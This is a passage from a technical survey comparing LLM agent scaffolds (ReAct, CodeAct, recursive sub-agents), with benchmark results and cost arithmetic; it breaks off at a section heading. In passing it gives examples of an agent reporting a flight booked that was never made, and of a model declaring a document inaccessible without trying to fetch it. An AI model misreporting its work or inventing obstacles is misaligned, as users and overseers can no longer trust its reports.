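# Comparing LLM agent scaffolds: ReAct, CodeAct and recursive sub-agents on multi-step tasks

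## What is an agent scaffold, and in what ways can two scaffolds differ?

An agent scaffold is the program that surrounds a large language model and turns the model's output into actions. A model on its own takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file or run a search, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The scaffold assembles the text that the model reads, carries out the actions that the model requests, returns the results and decides when to stop. The model and scaffold together form an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where "harness" is the other common name for the scaffold.

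Some authors use "scaffold" for what exists before a run begins (the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the list of available sub-agents) and "harness" for the program that runs it all. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) reject this distinction in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, arguing that real systems keep rebuilding those prompts and tool lists during the run. An evaluation harness is a separate thing, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the infrastructure that hands out test tasks, records what happens and grades the results.

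ReAct, CodeAct and recursive scaffolds all run on the same basic loop, so they are not quite rival kinds of agent. In ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, the model writes a thought and one action, then reads the result before writing the next thought. In CodeAct, the model writes its actions as programs. In recursive designs, the model can call itself to handle part of its task.

### The agent loop

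*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Codex first builds a prompt containing general instructions, descriptions of the tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search), rules about file and network access, the current folder, and finally the user's request. The model replies with some reasoning and a request to run the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. This request is only text in a format that Codex recognises, and Codex runs the command. It then adds the reasoning, the request and the file's contents to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. Codex shows that reply to the user, and the run ends.

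A model's context is the text it receives in one call. Context length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process, and each model has a maximum, called the context window, that covers both input and output. A turn is one pass through the loop, with one call to the main model. Bolin instead uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final answer, which can include hundreds of model calls, so turn counts from different sources may not be comparable. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the model's output, its actions and their results. Anthropic distinguishes this record from the outcome. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

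In the simplest loop, the context contains the whole trajectory so far, because the model has no other record of its earlier steps. Each Codex prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the prompt grows with every turn. Once it passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the accumulated messages with a shorter version. After that, the context no longer contains everything that has happened, and much of scaffold design concerns this difference between the trajectory and the context.

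### A formal definition

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, reduce the scaffold to three procedures, written here as C, U and T. They operate on a state s, which holds the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. Starting from the initial state s₀, and for as long as T(sₜ) = 0, the agent repeats three steps:

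```
cₜ = C(sₜ)                    build the context
aₜ ~ m(cₜ)                    call the model
(oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(sₜ, aₜ)        carry out the action, update the state
```

C selects what the model m sees. The sign ~ means that the model samples the action a from a probability distribution, so the same context can produce different replies. U executes the action, collects the observation o and updates the state. T checks the state and returns 1 when the run should end. In the Codex example, C concatenates the messages, U runs the shell command and records its output, and T ends the run after a reply without a tool request. The scaffold h is the triple (C, U, T), the agent is the pair (m, h), and a scoring rule assigns the trajectory a number between 0 and 1.

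A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and readers can't attribute it to the model alone without knowing C, U and T. In the medical experiments, the scaffold and its fit with the model account for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

Other authors list more parts. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) count six in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, and Gertler and colleagues count eight. Gertler and colleagues separate the sandbox, which determines what a process can reach, from the permission rules, which determine what it may do without asking, because an agent inside an intact sandbox can still destroy files in its own folder. The three procedures are enough for comparing loops, since the sandbox and permissions both restrict what U will execute. Wang, Zhao and Ding also include in U any auxiliary calls to a model, such as one that summarises old history.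 Delegation to further model calls fits there too, so it needs no fourth procedure.

### Benchmarks, and a small example

The scores in scaffold comparisons come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions for a general assistant, each with one short correct answer. They call for web browsing, files and other tools, and their three levels rise with the number of steps and tools. SWE-bench Verified has 500 human-reviewed problem reports from open-source Python projects, which the agent must fix so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI curated this set but has since stopped using it, citing flawed tests and models that had seen the solutions in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues,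 2025) tests whether a model writes correct function calls, in sequence or in parallel, and whether it abstains when it should. In *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025), the model gets a long input made of many items and must give a count or comparison that depends on judging them one by one.

OOLONG also suggests a toy task that makes it easy to follow how different scaffolds work. A company has 40 letters from customers, each 900 tokens long, and wants to know how many complain of late delivery. Many of the complaints never use the word "late"; one customer writes that the cake came on the Tuesday after the party. Another letter uses the word, but only to apologise for a late payment. A keyword search will therefore give the wrong number, so a model has to read every letter. Judging one letter is easy, and so is adding up 40 judgments. Bertsch and colleagues found that models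 fail on such tasks mostly because they struggle to locate and aggregate the items in a long input, and much less because they mislabel individual items. Most of the models they tried scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens.

The letters total 36,000 tokens, well within the 272,000-token input limit of GPT-5, a 2025 model, so the limit does not force the choice of scaffold. The arithmetic assumes that the base prompt (instructions, tool descriptions and the question) takes 2,000 tokens and that the model writes 100 tokens per turn, including both its thought and its action.

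### Three design choices

Anyone who builds a scaffold for the letters has to settle what an action looks like. It can be a structured tool call, that is, a tool's name plus arguments in a fixed format, usually JSON:

```
{"tool": "read_letter", "number": 7}
```

An action can also be a program, called a code action, which the scaffold runs and which may call several tools, loop over inputs and store results. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), who introduced CodeAct in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, point out that one for-loop can apply the same sequence of tools to every input, whereas JSON takes a separate action for each. The difference is somewhat smaller for current models, which can issue several structured calls in parallel. But unlike a program, parallel calls cannot feed one result into the next without going back to the model. If variables persist between turns,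 the program runs in an interpreter session, which the literature calls a REPL (read-eval-print loop).

Scaffolds can also differ in where they keep long data. The 40 letters can go straight into the prompt, or they can stay in a file or variable from which the model reads the parts it needs, which is called context offloading. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the user's whole prompt becomes a variable in a Python session. The model starts with only a few facts about that variable, such as its length and first few words, and the scaffold truncates whatever the model's programs print before returning it. The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than the model could write in one reply.

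Scaffolds also differ in whether parts of the task get their own context. In a single loop, everything the model reads stays in one growing context, at least until compaction. A scaffold can instead pass a piece of the task to a sub-call, which is a single fresh call to a model, or to a sub-agent, which has its own loop and a fresh context and returns only its result. Recursion depth is the number of levels of delegation the scaffold allows, with 0 meaning none. In Zhang and colleagues' system, sub-calls go to plain models at depth 1, but at greater depths they can go to recursive agents that delegate further.

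These choices can vary separately. Four of the scaffolds that Zhang and colleagues tested all write their actions as code, and they occupy every combination of the other two choices:

| | No sub-calls | Sub-calls |
|---|---|---|
| Input in the context | CodeAct with a search tool | CodeAct with sub-calls |
| Input in a variable | Recursive model, depth 0 | Recursive model, depth 1 |

The first cell of the grid also adds a search tool, so the grid does not perfectly isolate the two differences. Still, comparing only the first cell with the last changes both at once, so the reader cannot tell which one mattered.

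These choices affect one another. A scaffold with structured tool calls can offer delegation as one more tool, but the model has to write out each delegated task in words. If delegation is instead a function inside the interpreter session, the model can write a short loop that launches a sub-call for every letter. Zhang and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important feature of their design.

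### Why the names mislead

None of the three names specifies all three choices. CodeAct specifies the action format and keeps the ReAct loop. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe each turn as an observation, optional reasoning and an action, which is the ReAct cycle with Python code as the action. Zhang and colleagues describe CodeAct as executing code "inside of a ReAct loop". Their own recursive models keep the loop and the interpreter, but move the prompt into a variable and add a function for calling a model.

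*AstaBench* (2025), a test suite for agents that do scientific research, includes two baselines that overlap. One, called ReAct, uses the model's native JSON tool calls. The other, Smolagents Coder, is also a ReAct agent by the paper's own description, but it writes its actions as code. A difference between their scores can be evidence about action formats, but it doesn't show that one loop is better than another.

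Many ReAct baselines also have a code tool. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares two scaffolds that have separate planning steps with a ReAct baseline that has a shell, Python and a web browser. In *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), which is about automatically reproducing research papers, the ReAct baseline can execute code, handle files and search the web. The model in either baseline can write a for-loop when one would help. The contrast with CodeAct is therefore narrower than the names suggest, and comes down to whether code is the only way to act and whether a program can call the other tools. Smolagents Coder exposes all its tools as Python functions, so one program can search, filter the results and search again. When the browser and Python are separate tools, the model may have to carry results between them through its context.

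Papers also disagree on whether "ReAct" includes a written thought. *Turbo Harness* (2026) uses the name for the basic tool-calling loop plus worked examples and an explicit instruction to produce a thought with each action, and calls the loop without these additions "Default". *AstaBench* uses "ReAct" for a deliberately minimal loop. ReAct scores from two papers can therefore measure different things. Working systems are even harder to label. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 coding agents and found that 11 combine several kinds of loop.

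The oddest case is *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026), where the ReAct baseline for deciding appeals over medical coverage is one call to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt contains the whole case and its source documents, and the model replies with its decision. The paper defends this baseline as what a competent engineering team would deploy, which may well be true. Whether such a program counts as an agent depends on the definition. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) admits a single model call as a degenerate case, whereas *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires a loop, a tool interface, context management and control mechanisms. In the notation above, T ends the run after the first reply. The model never receives an observation, so a system that beats this baseline has not been compared with a ReAct loop.

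## How does ReAct work, and what do its written thoughts contribute?

ReAct began as a prompting method. By 2022, researchers knew that models often answer better when they first reason in text, and others had used models to choose actions in games and web browsers. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had one model alternate between reasoning and acting.

ReAct starts with an agent that can take any action in a set A, such as searching Wikipedia or opening a cupboard in a text game. It enlarges this set to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so any piece of text also counts as an action. An action from L is called a thought. A thought doesn't change the environment or return new information. It only extends the context from cₜ to (cₜ, âₜ), so it can help only by changing what the model writes next.

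One of the worked examples that Yao and colleagues put in their prompt concerns the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. The question asks for the elevation range of the area that its eastern sector extends into. In shortened form, the example runs:

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the area first, then its elevation | Search[Colorado orogeny] | A mountain-building episode in Colorado |
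| Nothing here about the eastern sector | Lookup[eastern sector] | It extends into the High Plains |
| Now the elevation of the High Plains | Search[High Plains] | The name covers two regions |
| The American one is meant | Search[High Plains (United States)] | They rise from about 1,800 to 7,000 ft |
| That answers the question | Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

The opening thought is a plan, and a later one records that a search did not return the needed fact. Without the thoughts, the context would still hold every observation, but the model would have to choose each next command without writing out its reasoning. Yao and colleagues had the model write a thought before every action in question answering and fact checking. In tasks with dozens of actions, the model decided when to write one.

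### The original experiments

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with Google's PaLM-540B model. In the main experiments, they gave the model one to six worked examples in the prompt and did no further training. The tasks came from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages; FEVER, which has claims to check against Wikipedia; ALFWorld, a text game about household chores; and WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products. For comparison, they made an action-only prompt by deleting the thoughts from the ReAct examples, and a reasoning-only prompt by deleting the actions and observations.

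| Benchmark | Actions only | Reasoning only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact match | 25.7 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| FEVER, accuracy | 58.9 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld, success rate | 45 | not tested | 71 |
| WebShop, success rate | 30.1 | not tested | 40.0 |

ReAct beat acting without thoughts on all four benchmarks. The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts, but even ReAct's worst prompt, at 48%, did better than the best prompt without thoughts. On HotpotQA, however, ReAct scored lower than both reasoning without tools and a prompt that asked for the answer straight away (28.7).

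Part of the trouble was the search tool, which Yao and colleagues had deliberately limited to returning the first five sentences of a page. When they labelled a sample of runs by hand, unhelpful search results accounted for 23% of ReAct's failures. Reasoning errors, including repeating the same thought and action over and over, accounted for 47%. Made-up facts or reasoning caused 56% of failures in the model without tools, but none of ReAct's. The best HotpotQA score, 35.1, came from combining the methods. If ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the program took a majority vote over 21 reasoning-only attempts.

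Another test in the same paper suggests that the content of a thought matters. Yao and colleagues rewrote the ALFWorld examples so that thoughts only restated the goal and the current subgoal, without reasoning about where an object might be or whether a subgoal was complete. Success fell from 71% to 53%.

### The brittleness critique

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) doubted that the thoughts explained ReAct's success in ALFWorld. They changed only the worked examples in the prompt. In one version they gathered all the thoughts into a single plan at the start. In another they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step. They also swapped both examples for examples of a different household task. In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri,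 Verma and Kambhampati (2025) added a baseline with no thoughts. The table gives ALFWorld success rates in per cent.

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | One plan at the start | Placebo | Examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

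The collapse in the last column is the most consistent result, but smaller changes also hurt performance. Replacing 36 names in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 27.6% to 1.6%, although GPT-3.5-Instruct lost only about three points. When the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two, GPT-3.5-Instruct fell from 52% to 9%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were doing something close to retrieval, copying the steps of a similar example and changing the names.

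Some of the collapse may come from missing instructions, because the examples also teach the model which commands it can type. For heating tasks, Verma and colleagues gave the model two examples of simply putting an object somewhere, which contain no command for heating. Missing instructions can't explain all of the collapse, because GPT-3.5-Instruct also fell to zero on putting tasks when the examples showed heating, which includes picking up and placing an object.

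The evidence against the thoughts themselves is weaker. A plan at the start is still a thought, so its success shows that the model did not need to interleave reasoning with action in this game. The placebo is a better test, but its results vary by model. It beat ReAct by ten points with GPT-4 and lost by almost 27 with Claude 3 Opus, though both figures rest on only 60 games. The ReAct baselines are also oddly low. Yao and colleagues had reached 78% with an older GPT-3 model, and GPT-4o scored zero under every prompt because it wrote explanations where the game expected bare commands. Some of these scores may reflect chat models' trouble with an unfamiliar text format more than their reasoning. In WebShop, where no condition got above 8%, the differences are too small to support a conclusion.

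### Thoughts in current models

Developers now train models to reason before they answer and to issue structured tool calls, which remove most of the parsing trouble that GPT-4o had. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes such a model as generating, at every turn, a chain of thought from the current context and then an action from both. This is ReAct's pattern without the worked examples. The critique's main finding therefore does not directly apply, because the prompt contains no example for the task to resemble. It may still matter for scaffolds that add worked examples, as the ReAct variant in *Turbo Harness* does.

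The placebo question still applies, but newer evidence supports a different answer. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small open models that can work with or without reasoning. The agent must move unlocked log files to an archive and leave locked files alone. Occasionally, a background process flips the lock on one file and announces which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. The agent has to work that out from the history, which stays in the prompt throughout. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% with reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

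Mouseli and Moayedi then replaced the model's reasoning with an equal length of dots, or with reasoning from another run. Neither gave the same benefit. When they inserted reasoning written for a history that differed in one lock, the model acted on that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it. The content of the thought therefore does steer the action in this task. The placebo result probably differs because ALFWorld's rooms change only when the agent changes them and a recent observation often makes the next step obvious, while the lock task needs a small calculation before each move. The Qwen models also learned to reason in training, whereas the older models were imitating the thoughts in a prompt.

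#### Keeping old thoughts

A scaffold's designer must also decide whether to keep old thoughts in the context. In eight-turn runs, keeping them lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by only half a percentage point, if the model reasoned afresh at each turn. In sixteen-turn runs, the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.7%. Old notes can also mislead the model. Mouseli and Moayedi set up 75 cases in which an earlier note correctly called a file unlocked and a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases, compared with 10 when the scaffold had removed the notes. Fresh reasoning reduced the 31 only to 21.

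MiniMax (2025) reports much larger gains from keeping old thoughts with its M2 model. Its score rose from 67.9 to 75.7 on GAIA and from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, but only from 67.2 to 69.4 on SWE-bench Verified. Longer runs may explain part of the contrast with Qwen. The models' designs may explain another part, since Qwen3's standard prompt format deletes earlier reasoning, while MiniMax designed M2 to have it. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), MiniMax traced frequent failures to applications that did not pass the thoughts back to the model, partly because a widely used OpenAI interface had no way to do so.

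#### Thoughts as a tool, and thoughts that hurt

A scaffold can also add thoughts through a tool. In March 2025 Anthropic published a "think" tool for its Claude models and recommended it for long chains of tool calls and tasks with detailed policies. The tool fetches nothing and changes nothing except the log, where it adds the thought, according to the definition reproduced by Willison (2025) in *The "think" tool*. This matches Yao and colleagues' definition of a thought, but in the form of a structured tool call. With a tuned prompt, Claude did 54% better than its baseline on simulated airline customer service, as The Decoder reported, but the gain on SWE-bench was 1.6%. By December 2025 Anthropic was recommending Claude's built-in reasoning instead in most cases. Docker likewise advises in its *Think Tool* documentation that models with built-in reasoning do not need the tool.

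More thinking does not always improve results. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes runs in which a model got a calculation wrong by reasoning through it when it should have used a code tool. In another run, the model decided that it couldn't access an online document without trying to fetch it. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that thinking before each action helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus with perception and planning in physical tasks, but could make basic movement control worse.

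### The letters, one at a time

In the example of the 40 customer letters, a ReAct agent with a tool for reading one letter at a time would use its thoughts to keep count. After reading about the cake that came on the Tuesday after the party, it might write that this is the fourth late delivery so far, and then ask for the next letter. It judges each letter while that letter is the newest thing in its context, and doesn't have to judge all 40 at the end. But if it miscounts once, the error will probably carry through to the final total.

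The run takes 41 calls: 40 that each request a letter, and one that gives the answer. Let B be the base prompt and d the number of tokens that each turn adds. The prompt for call k then has B + (k − 1)d tokens, because it repeats everything from the earlier turns. Over n reading turns, the input adds up to

```
nB + d · n(n − 1)/2
```

Here B is 2,000 and d is 1,000, made up of a 900-token letter and 100 tokens of thought and action. The 40 reading turns use 80,000 + 780,000 = 860,000 input tokens. The final call, with all the letters in its context, adds 42,000, for a total of 902,000. The letters contain only 36,000 tokens. Since the second term grows with the square of n, the reading turns for 80 letters would use about 3.3 million tokens. If the scaffold keeps the thoughts in context, an extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning per turn would raise the total for the 40 reading turns to 1.64 million.

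Real runs show the same imbalance between input and output. Bhambri and colleagues estimate that their ReAct experiments used about 14 million input tokens and only 150,000 output tokens for 134 ALFWorld games, or over 100,000 input tokens and roughly 1,100 output tokens per game.

Prompt caching makes much of this repetition cheaper. The provider stores the results of processing a prompt and reuses them when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. In the letters run, each prompt begins with the entire previous one, so 860,000 of the 902,000 tokens can come from the cache and only 42,000 are new. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input costs as much as 128,000 uncached tokens. Caching does not shorten the context, and the agent must still make 41 calls in sequence. Compaction also interferes with caching, because rewriting the early part of a prompt breaks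 the match with the stored version.

Parallel tool calls reduce the number of turns. If the model requests ten letters at a time and still writes 100 tokens per turn, the run takes five model calls and 101,000 input tokens. If it requests all 40 at once, the run takes two model calls and about 40,000 input tokens. In both cases, the model no longer writes a separate thought after each letter. When all 40 letters arrive together, it has to find and add up the complaints across one long input, which Bertsch and colleagues found models do badly. A model with built-in reasoning can still go through the letters one by one before it answers, but the loop doesn't require it to. Parallel calls would not have helped in the Colorado example, where each step depended on the result of the one before.

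### How common the loop is

Despite its cost, the ReAct loop is the usual way to build a coding agent. Rombaut's April 2026 survey of source code found that seven of 13 coding agents use a sequential ReAct loop as their main control structure. These are SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, mini-swe-agent, Cline and OpenCode. Some of the other six use the loop as a component. DARS-Agent, for example, treats ReAct steps as nodes in a search tree and tries several alternatives at certain points. Agentless doesn't use the loop and instead runs a fixed series of stages with no feedback between them. The survey could include only agents with readable source code, which ruled out Claude Code and Cursor, so the count is weak evidence of how much people use each design.

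A weakness of the plain ReAct loop is that the model that does the work also decides when the work is finished. *DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds one model that can block an action before it runs and another that can reject a final answer if the evidence gathered so far doesn't support it. On GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, these checks raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-480B by 6.5 and 7.0 points. For Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model from late 2025, the changes were +1.0 and −0.3 points, both within noise. Opus may have benefited less because it already tested its own work. In the plain loop on SWE-bench Verified, it did so properly in 78.2% of runs, compared with 4.6% for Qwen3-Coder.

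## How does CodeAct work, and what did its first comparisons show?

CodeAct keeps the ReAct loop but makes each action a piece of Python. The scaffold runs the code in an interpreter and returns the printed output or error message. Tools appear to the model as Python functions, so one action can call a tool and process the result.

When Wang, Chen and colleagues published CodeAct in February 2024, earlier systems had already used models to write code that controlled robots, solved maths problems or played games. Most of these systems asked for the whole program at once and counted the task as failed if the program did not work the first time. In CodeAct, the model can run a few lines, look at the output and then decide what to write next.

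One of the paper's test tasks asks for the cost of a trip from city E to city A, with the cheaper flight and four nights in the cheapest hotel. Ai2, a research institute, published a full run of this task by the agent from *CodeNav* (2024), which also acts in code but first has to find the tools in a folder of source files. The agent looks up the flights and stores the lowest fare, 450, in a variable. In its next action it looks up the hotels, finds rooms at 120 and 50 a night, and adds four nights at the lower price to the stored fare. A single code action could do the whole job:

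```
flights = find_flights("E", "A", "2023-12-25")
fare = min(f["price"] for f in flights)
hotels = book_hotel("A")
room = min(h["price_per_night"] for h in hotels)
print(fare + 4 * room)          # 650
```

With one structured tool call per turn, the model would request the flights, read the list, request the hotels, read that list, and then do the sum itself or call a calculator. With CodeAct, the prices go from one line of code to the next without passing through the model's context.

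The last line matters because the model receives only what the program prints. Wang and colleagues warn that a model sometimes makes up a variable's content instead of printing it. After each action, the CodeNav scaffold lists the variables that changed to guard against this.

### The four claimed advantages

Wang and colleagues give four reasons to prefer code to JSON or a fixed text format. First, models are trained on a great deal of code, so the format is familiar. Second, code has control flow (loops and conditions) and data flow (one function's output becomes another's input). Third, the model can use existing Python packages, so nobody has to write a special tool for each job. Fourth, the interpreter already produces error messages, which the model can use to correct its program.

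The paper measures only the benefits of the model's familiarity with code and of code's control and data flow. It illustrates the benefits of packages and error messages with an example run, in which a small fine-tuned model processes a table, trains a regression model and plots the results, correcting its own errors. The run shows that the model can do this, but one run is not enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

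In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) later measured the effect of error feedback on the CodeAct paper's multi-tool tasks, using seven newer models that all wrote code. The models solved 62% of the tasks on average with a single attempt, and 74% when they could run the program, see the output or error, and revise.

Most of the remaining failures raised no error. In one example, the task calls for a hotel with a gym and no pool, and the program passes "-pool" to `book_hotel` as a preference. `book_hotel` keeps only hotels whose listed features include every requested word. No hotel lists "-pool", so it returns an empty list and the program continues. Error messages help when a program crashes, but not when it misuses a tool and still runs to the end.

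### One call at a time: API-Bank

To test familiarity alone, Wang and colleagues took away everything else that code can do. They gave 17 models tasks from API-Bank, an existing tool-use benchmark, and asked for exactly one tool call per task. In code, a call to add a diary entry looks like this:

```
AddAgenda(content="Meeting with John", time="2023-10-26 09:00:00")
```

The JSON version puts the same name and arguments in braces, and the text version separates them with commas. A call counted as correct if it returned the same result as the reference call.

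Code was the best format for eight models, JSON for five and text for four. Wang and colleagues take this as support for the familiarity argument, particularly for open models, which did badly with JSON. Llama 2 13B, for instance, got 38.1% of calls right in code and 8.5% in JSON. But it also got 37.3% right in text, and code and text were each best for four of the eight open models. If exposure to code were the main cause, code should have beaten an invented text format by more than that. The results fit at least as well with the narrower explanation that the open models of 2023 were bad at JSON.

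The strongest model in the study, a GPT-4 version from November 2023, instead did best with JSON, scoring 82.7%, compared with 76.7% in code and 73.4% in text. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies behind the closed models had trained them specifically on JSON. If so, a model's familiarity with a format depends on its training and can change with every release. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) has since compared code with JSON on 14 models released over 20 months.

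### Several tools at once: M3ToolEval

Control and data flow can help only when a task needs several tool calls. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that had such tasks and also allowed all three formats, so they wrote M3ToolEval. Its 82 tasks cover web browsing, finance, travel, science and information processing, and each area has its own tools. The prompt contains no worked examples. At each turn the model either acts or proposes an answer. A wrong answer uses up a turn, and the run ends when the model answers correctly or has taken ten turns.

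The table gives the success rates of seven of the 17 models, with the average number of turns per task in brackets.

| Model | Code | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 74.4% (5.5) | 52.4% (7.6) | 53.7% (7.7) |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1% (6.6) | 56.1% (7.6) | 45.1% (8.0) |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% (7.2) | 39.0% (8.3) | 29.3% (8.5) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 51.2% (7.0) | 26.8% (8.8) | 20.7% (9.2) |
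| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7% (8.8) | 31.7% (8.6) | 24.4% (8.9) |
| Lemur 70B | 13.4% (9.1) | 15.9% (9.3) | 12.2% (9.4) |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.0% (9.1) | 3.7% (9.8) | 3.7% (9.8) |

Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The newer GPT-4 solved 17 more tasks with code than with the next best format. That difference is almost three standard errors, even if we treat the runs in the two formats as independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

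The count of 12 is less impressive than this one result, partly because two of the 12 are ties. Code Llama 13B solved 4.9% of the tasks in every format, and Llama 2 13B solved none in any. With Code Llama 7B and 34B, code won by two tasks each. No open model reached 16% in any format, so nearly all the useful evidence comes from the nine closed models, seven of which did best with code.

The experiment mostly compared making many tool calls per turn with making one. The JSON and text prompts included the instruction "You can only invoke one tool at a time," while the code prompt encouraged the use of loops and conditions. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether Python is a better notation than JSON. A scaffold that accepted parallel structured calls would probably have scored somewhere between code and the single-call formats.

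#### The effect of the turn limit

The ten-turn limit makes the difference larger. A task that takes twelve page views is impossible with one call per turn, but a loop might do it in one action. A format that uses fewer turns to reach an answer also leaves more turns to try another if the first is wrong.

The stopping rule allows a rough estimate of how close the runs came to the limit. Suppose that every failed run lasted the full ten turns. If s is the success rate and T the average number of turns over all runs, then the successful runs took an average of

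```
(T − 10(1 − s)) / s
```

turns. For the newer GPT-4 this comes to about 4.0 turns with code, 5.4 with JSON and 5.7 with text. The typical success was well inside the limit in every format, which suggests that the cap accounts for only part of the 20-point gap. But a task that needed more than ten turns could never enter this average, and the published figures do not reveal how many such tasks there were.

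M3ToolEval was also designed to measure tool composition. It is a fair test of whether control and data flow help on tasks where they should, but a poor guide to the average benefit of code actions, because that depends on how often real tasks require combining tools. On API-Bank, where each task needed one call, the benefit was small and inconsistent.

### What persistent variables add

In the CodeNav run, the fare stayed in a variable between two actions, which works only if the scaffold keeps the interpreter session alive. A stateless scaffold starts a fresh interpreter for each action, so the second program would fail with a missing-variable error. The model would then have to look up the flights again or copy the number 450 from its context into the new program. Copying one number is easy, but to copy a table of 5,000 rows the model would have to print the whole table and write it out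 again, so in practice it would fetch the data a second time.

In *I-PTC*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared persistent with stateless interpreters in eight matched pairs of set-ups, using GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Their 240 tasks involve calendars, deliveries, payments and similar services, and the main set has a median of 51 tool calls per task. Persistence raised the success rate in all eight pairs, by 0.6 to 5.7 points, though several of these gains are within the variation between runs.

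The models did use the stored variables. When Mao and colleagues reran GPT-5.4's programs one by one in a fresh interpreter, 61% failed because something from an earlier program was missing. The clearest benefit came when a user asked a follow-up question about data the agent had already fetched. The full persistent system answered it in 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 27 to 31 for the stateless one.

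Persistence alone did not save tokens, however. With GPT-5.4 mini, average use rose from 72,000 to 129,000 tokens. If each piece of text is counted only once, the rise is just from 24,000 to 25,700, so most of the extra tokens probably came from resending the prompt over more turns. The large savings that Mao and colleagues report for their full system come mainly from a separate feature, which shows the model a tool's description only when the model requests it.

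#### When the interpreter forgets

Persistence matters more if a model has come to rely on it. *Agents Learn Their Runtime* (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B on runs from a persistent or a stateless interpreter, then tested each copy in both. In the main task, the agent must inspect items whose properties are hidden and choose a valuable set under a weight limit. The paper's first version (March 2026) found similar solution quality in all four combinations, but copies trained with persistence and then run without it hit missing-variable errors in about 80% of episodes.

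A revised version, *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026), varied how many tool calls one program may make before the scaffold stops it, and found a condition in which quality also collapses. The table gives the results for the copy trained with persistence, as a fraction of the best possible value.

| Calls allowed per program | Persistent interpreter | Stateless interpreter |
|---|---|---|
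| 80 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.66 | 0.07 |

With a limit of 80 calls, the stateless agent did fairly well but used 4.4 times as many tokens because it kept rebuilding its table of items. With a limit of 25, the scaffold stopped the inspection loop partway through and the reset erased the partial table, so the agent started again from the top of the list and hit the limit again. After its first turn, it made 681 calls on average and collected information on only 2.1 new items, whereas the agent with the persistent interpreter collected information on 13.2 new items in 89 calls.

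Restoring the variables after each interruption removed the missing-variable errors but recovered only 17% of the lost quality, because the agent still tended to start over. These effects may differ in size for other agents, since the experiments used small fine-tuned models and one main task, and the prompts differed along with the interpreters.

### The letters, searched and printed

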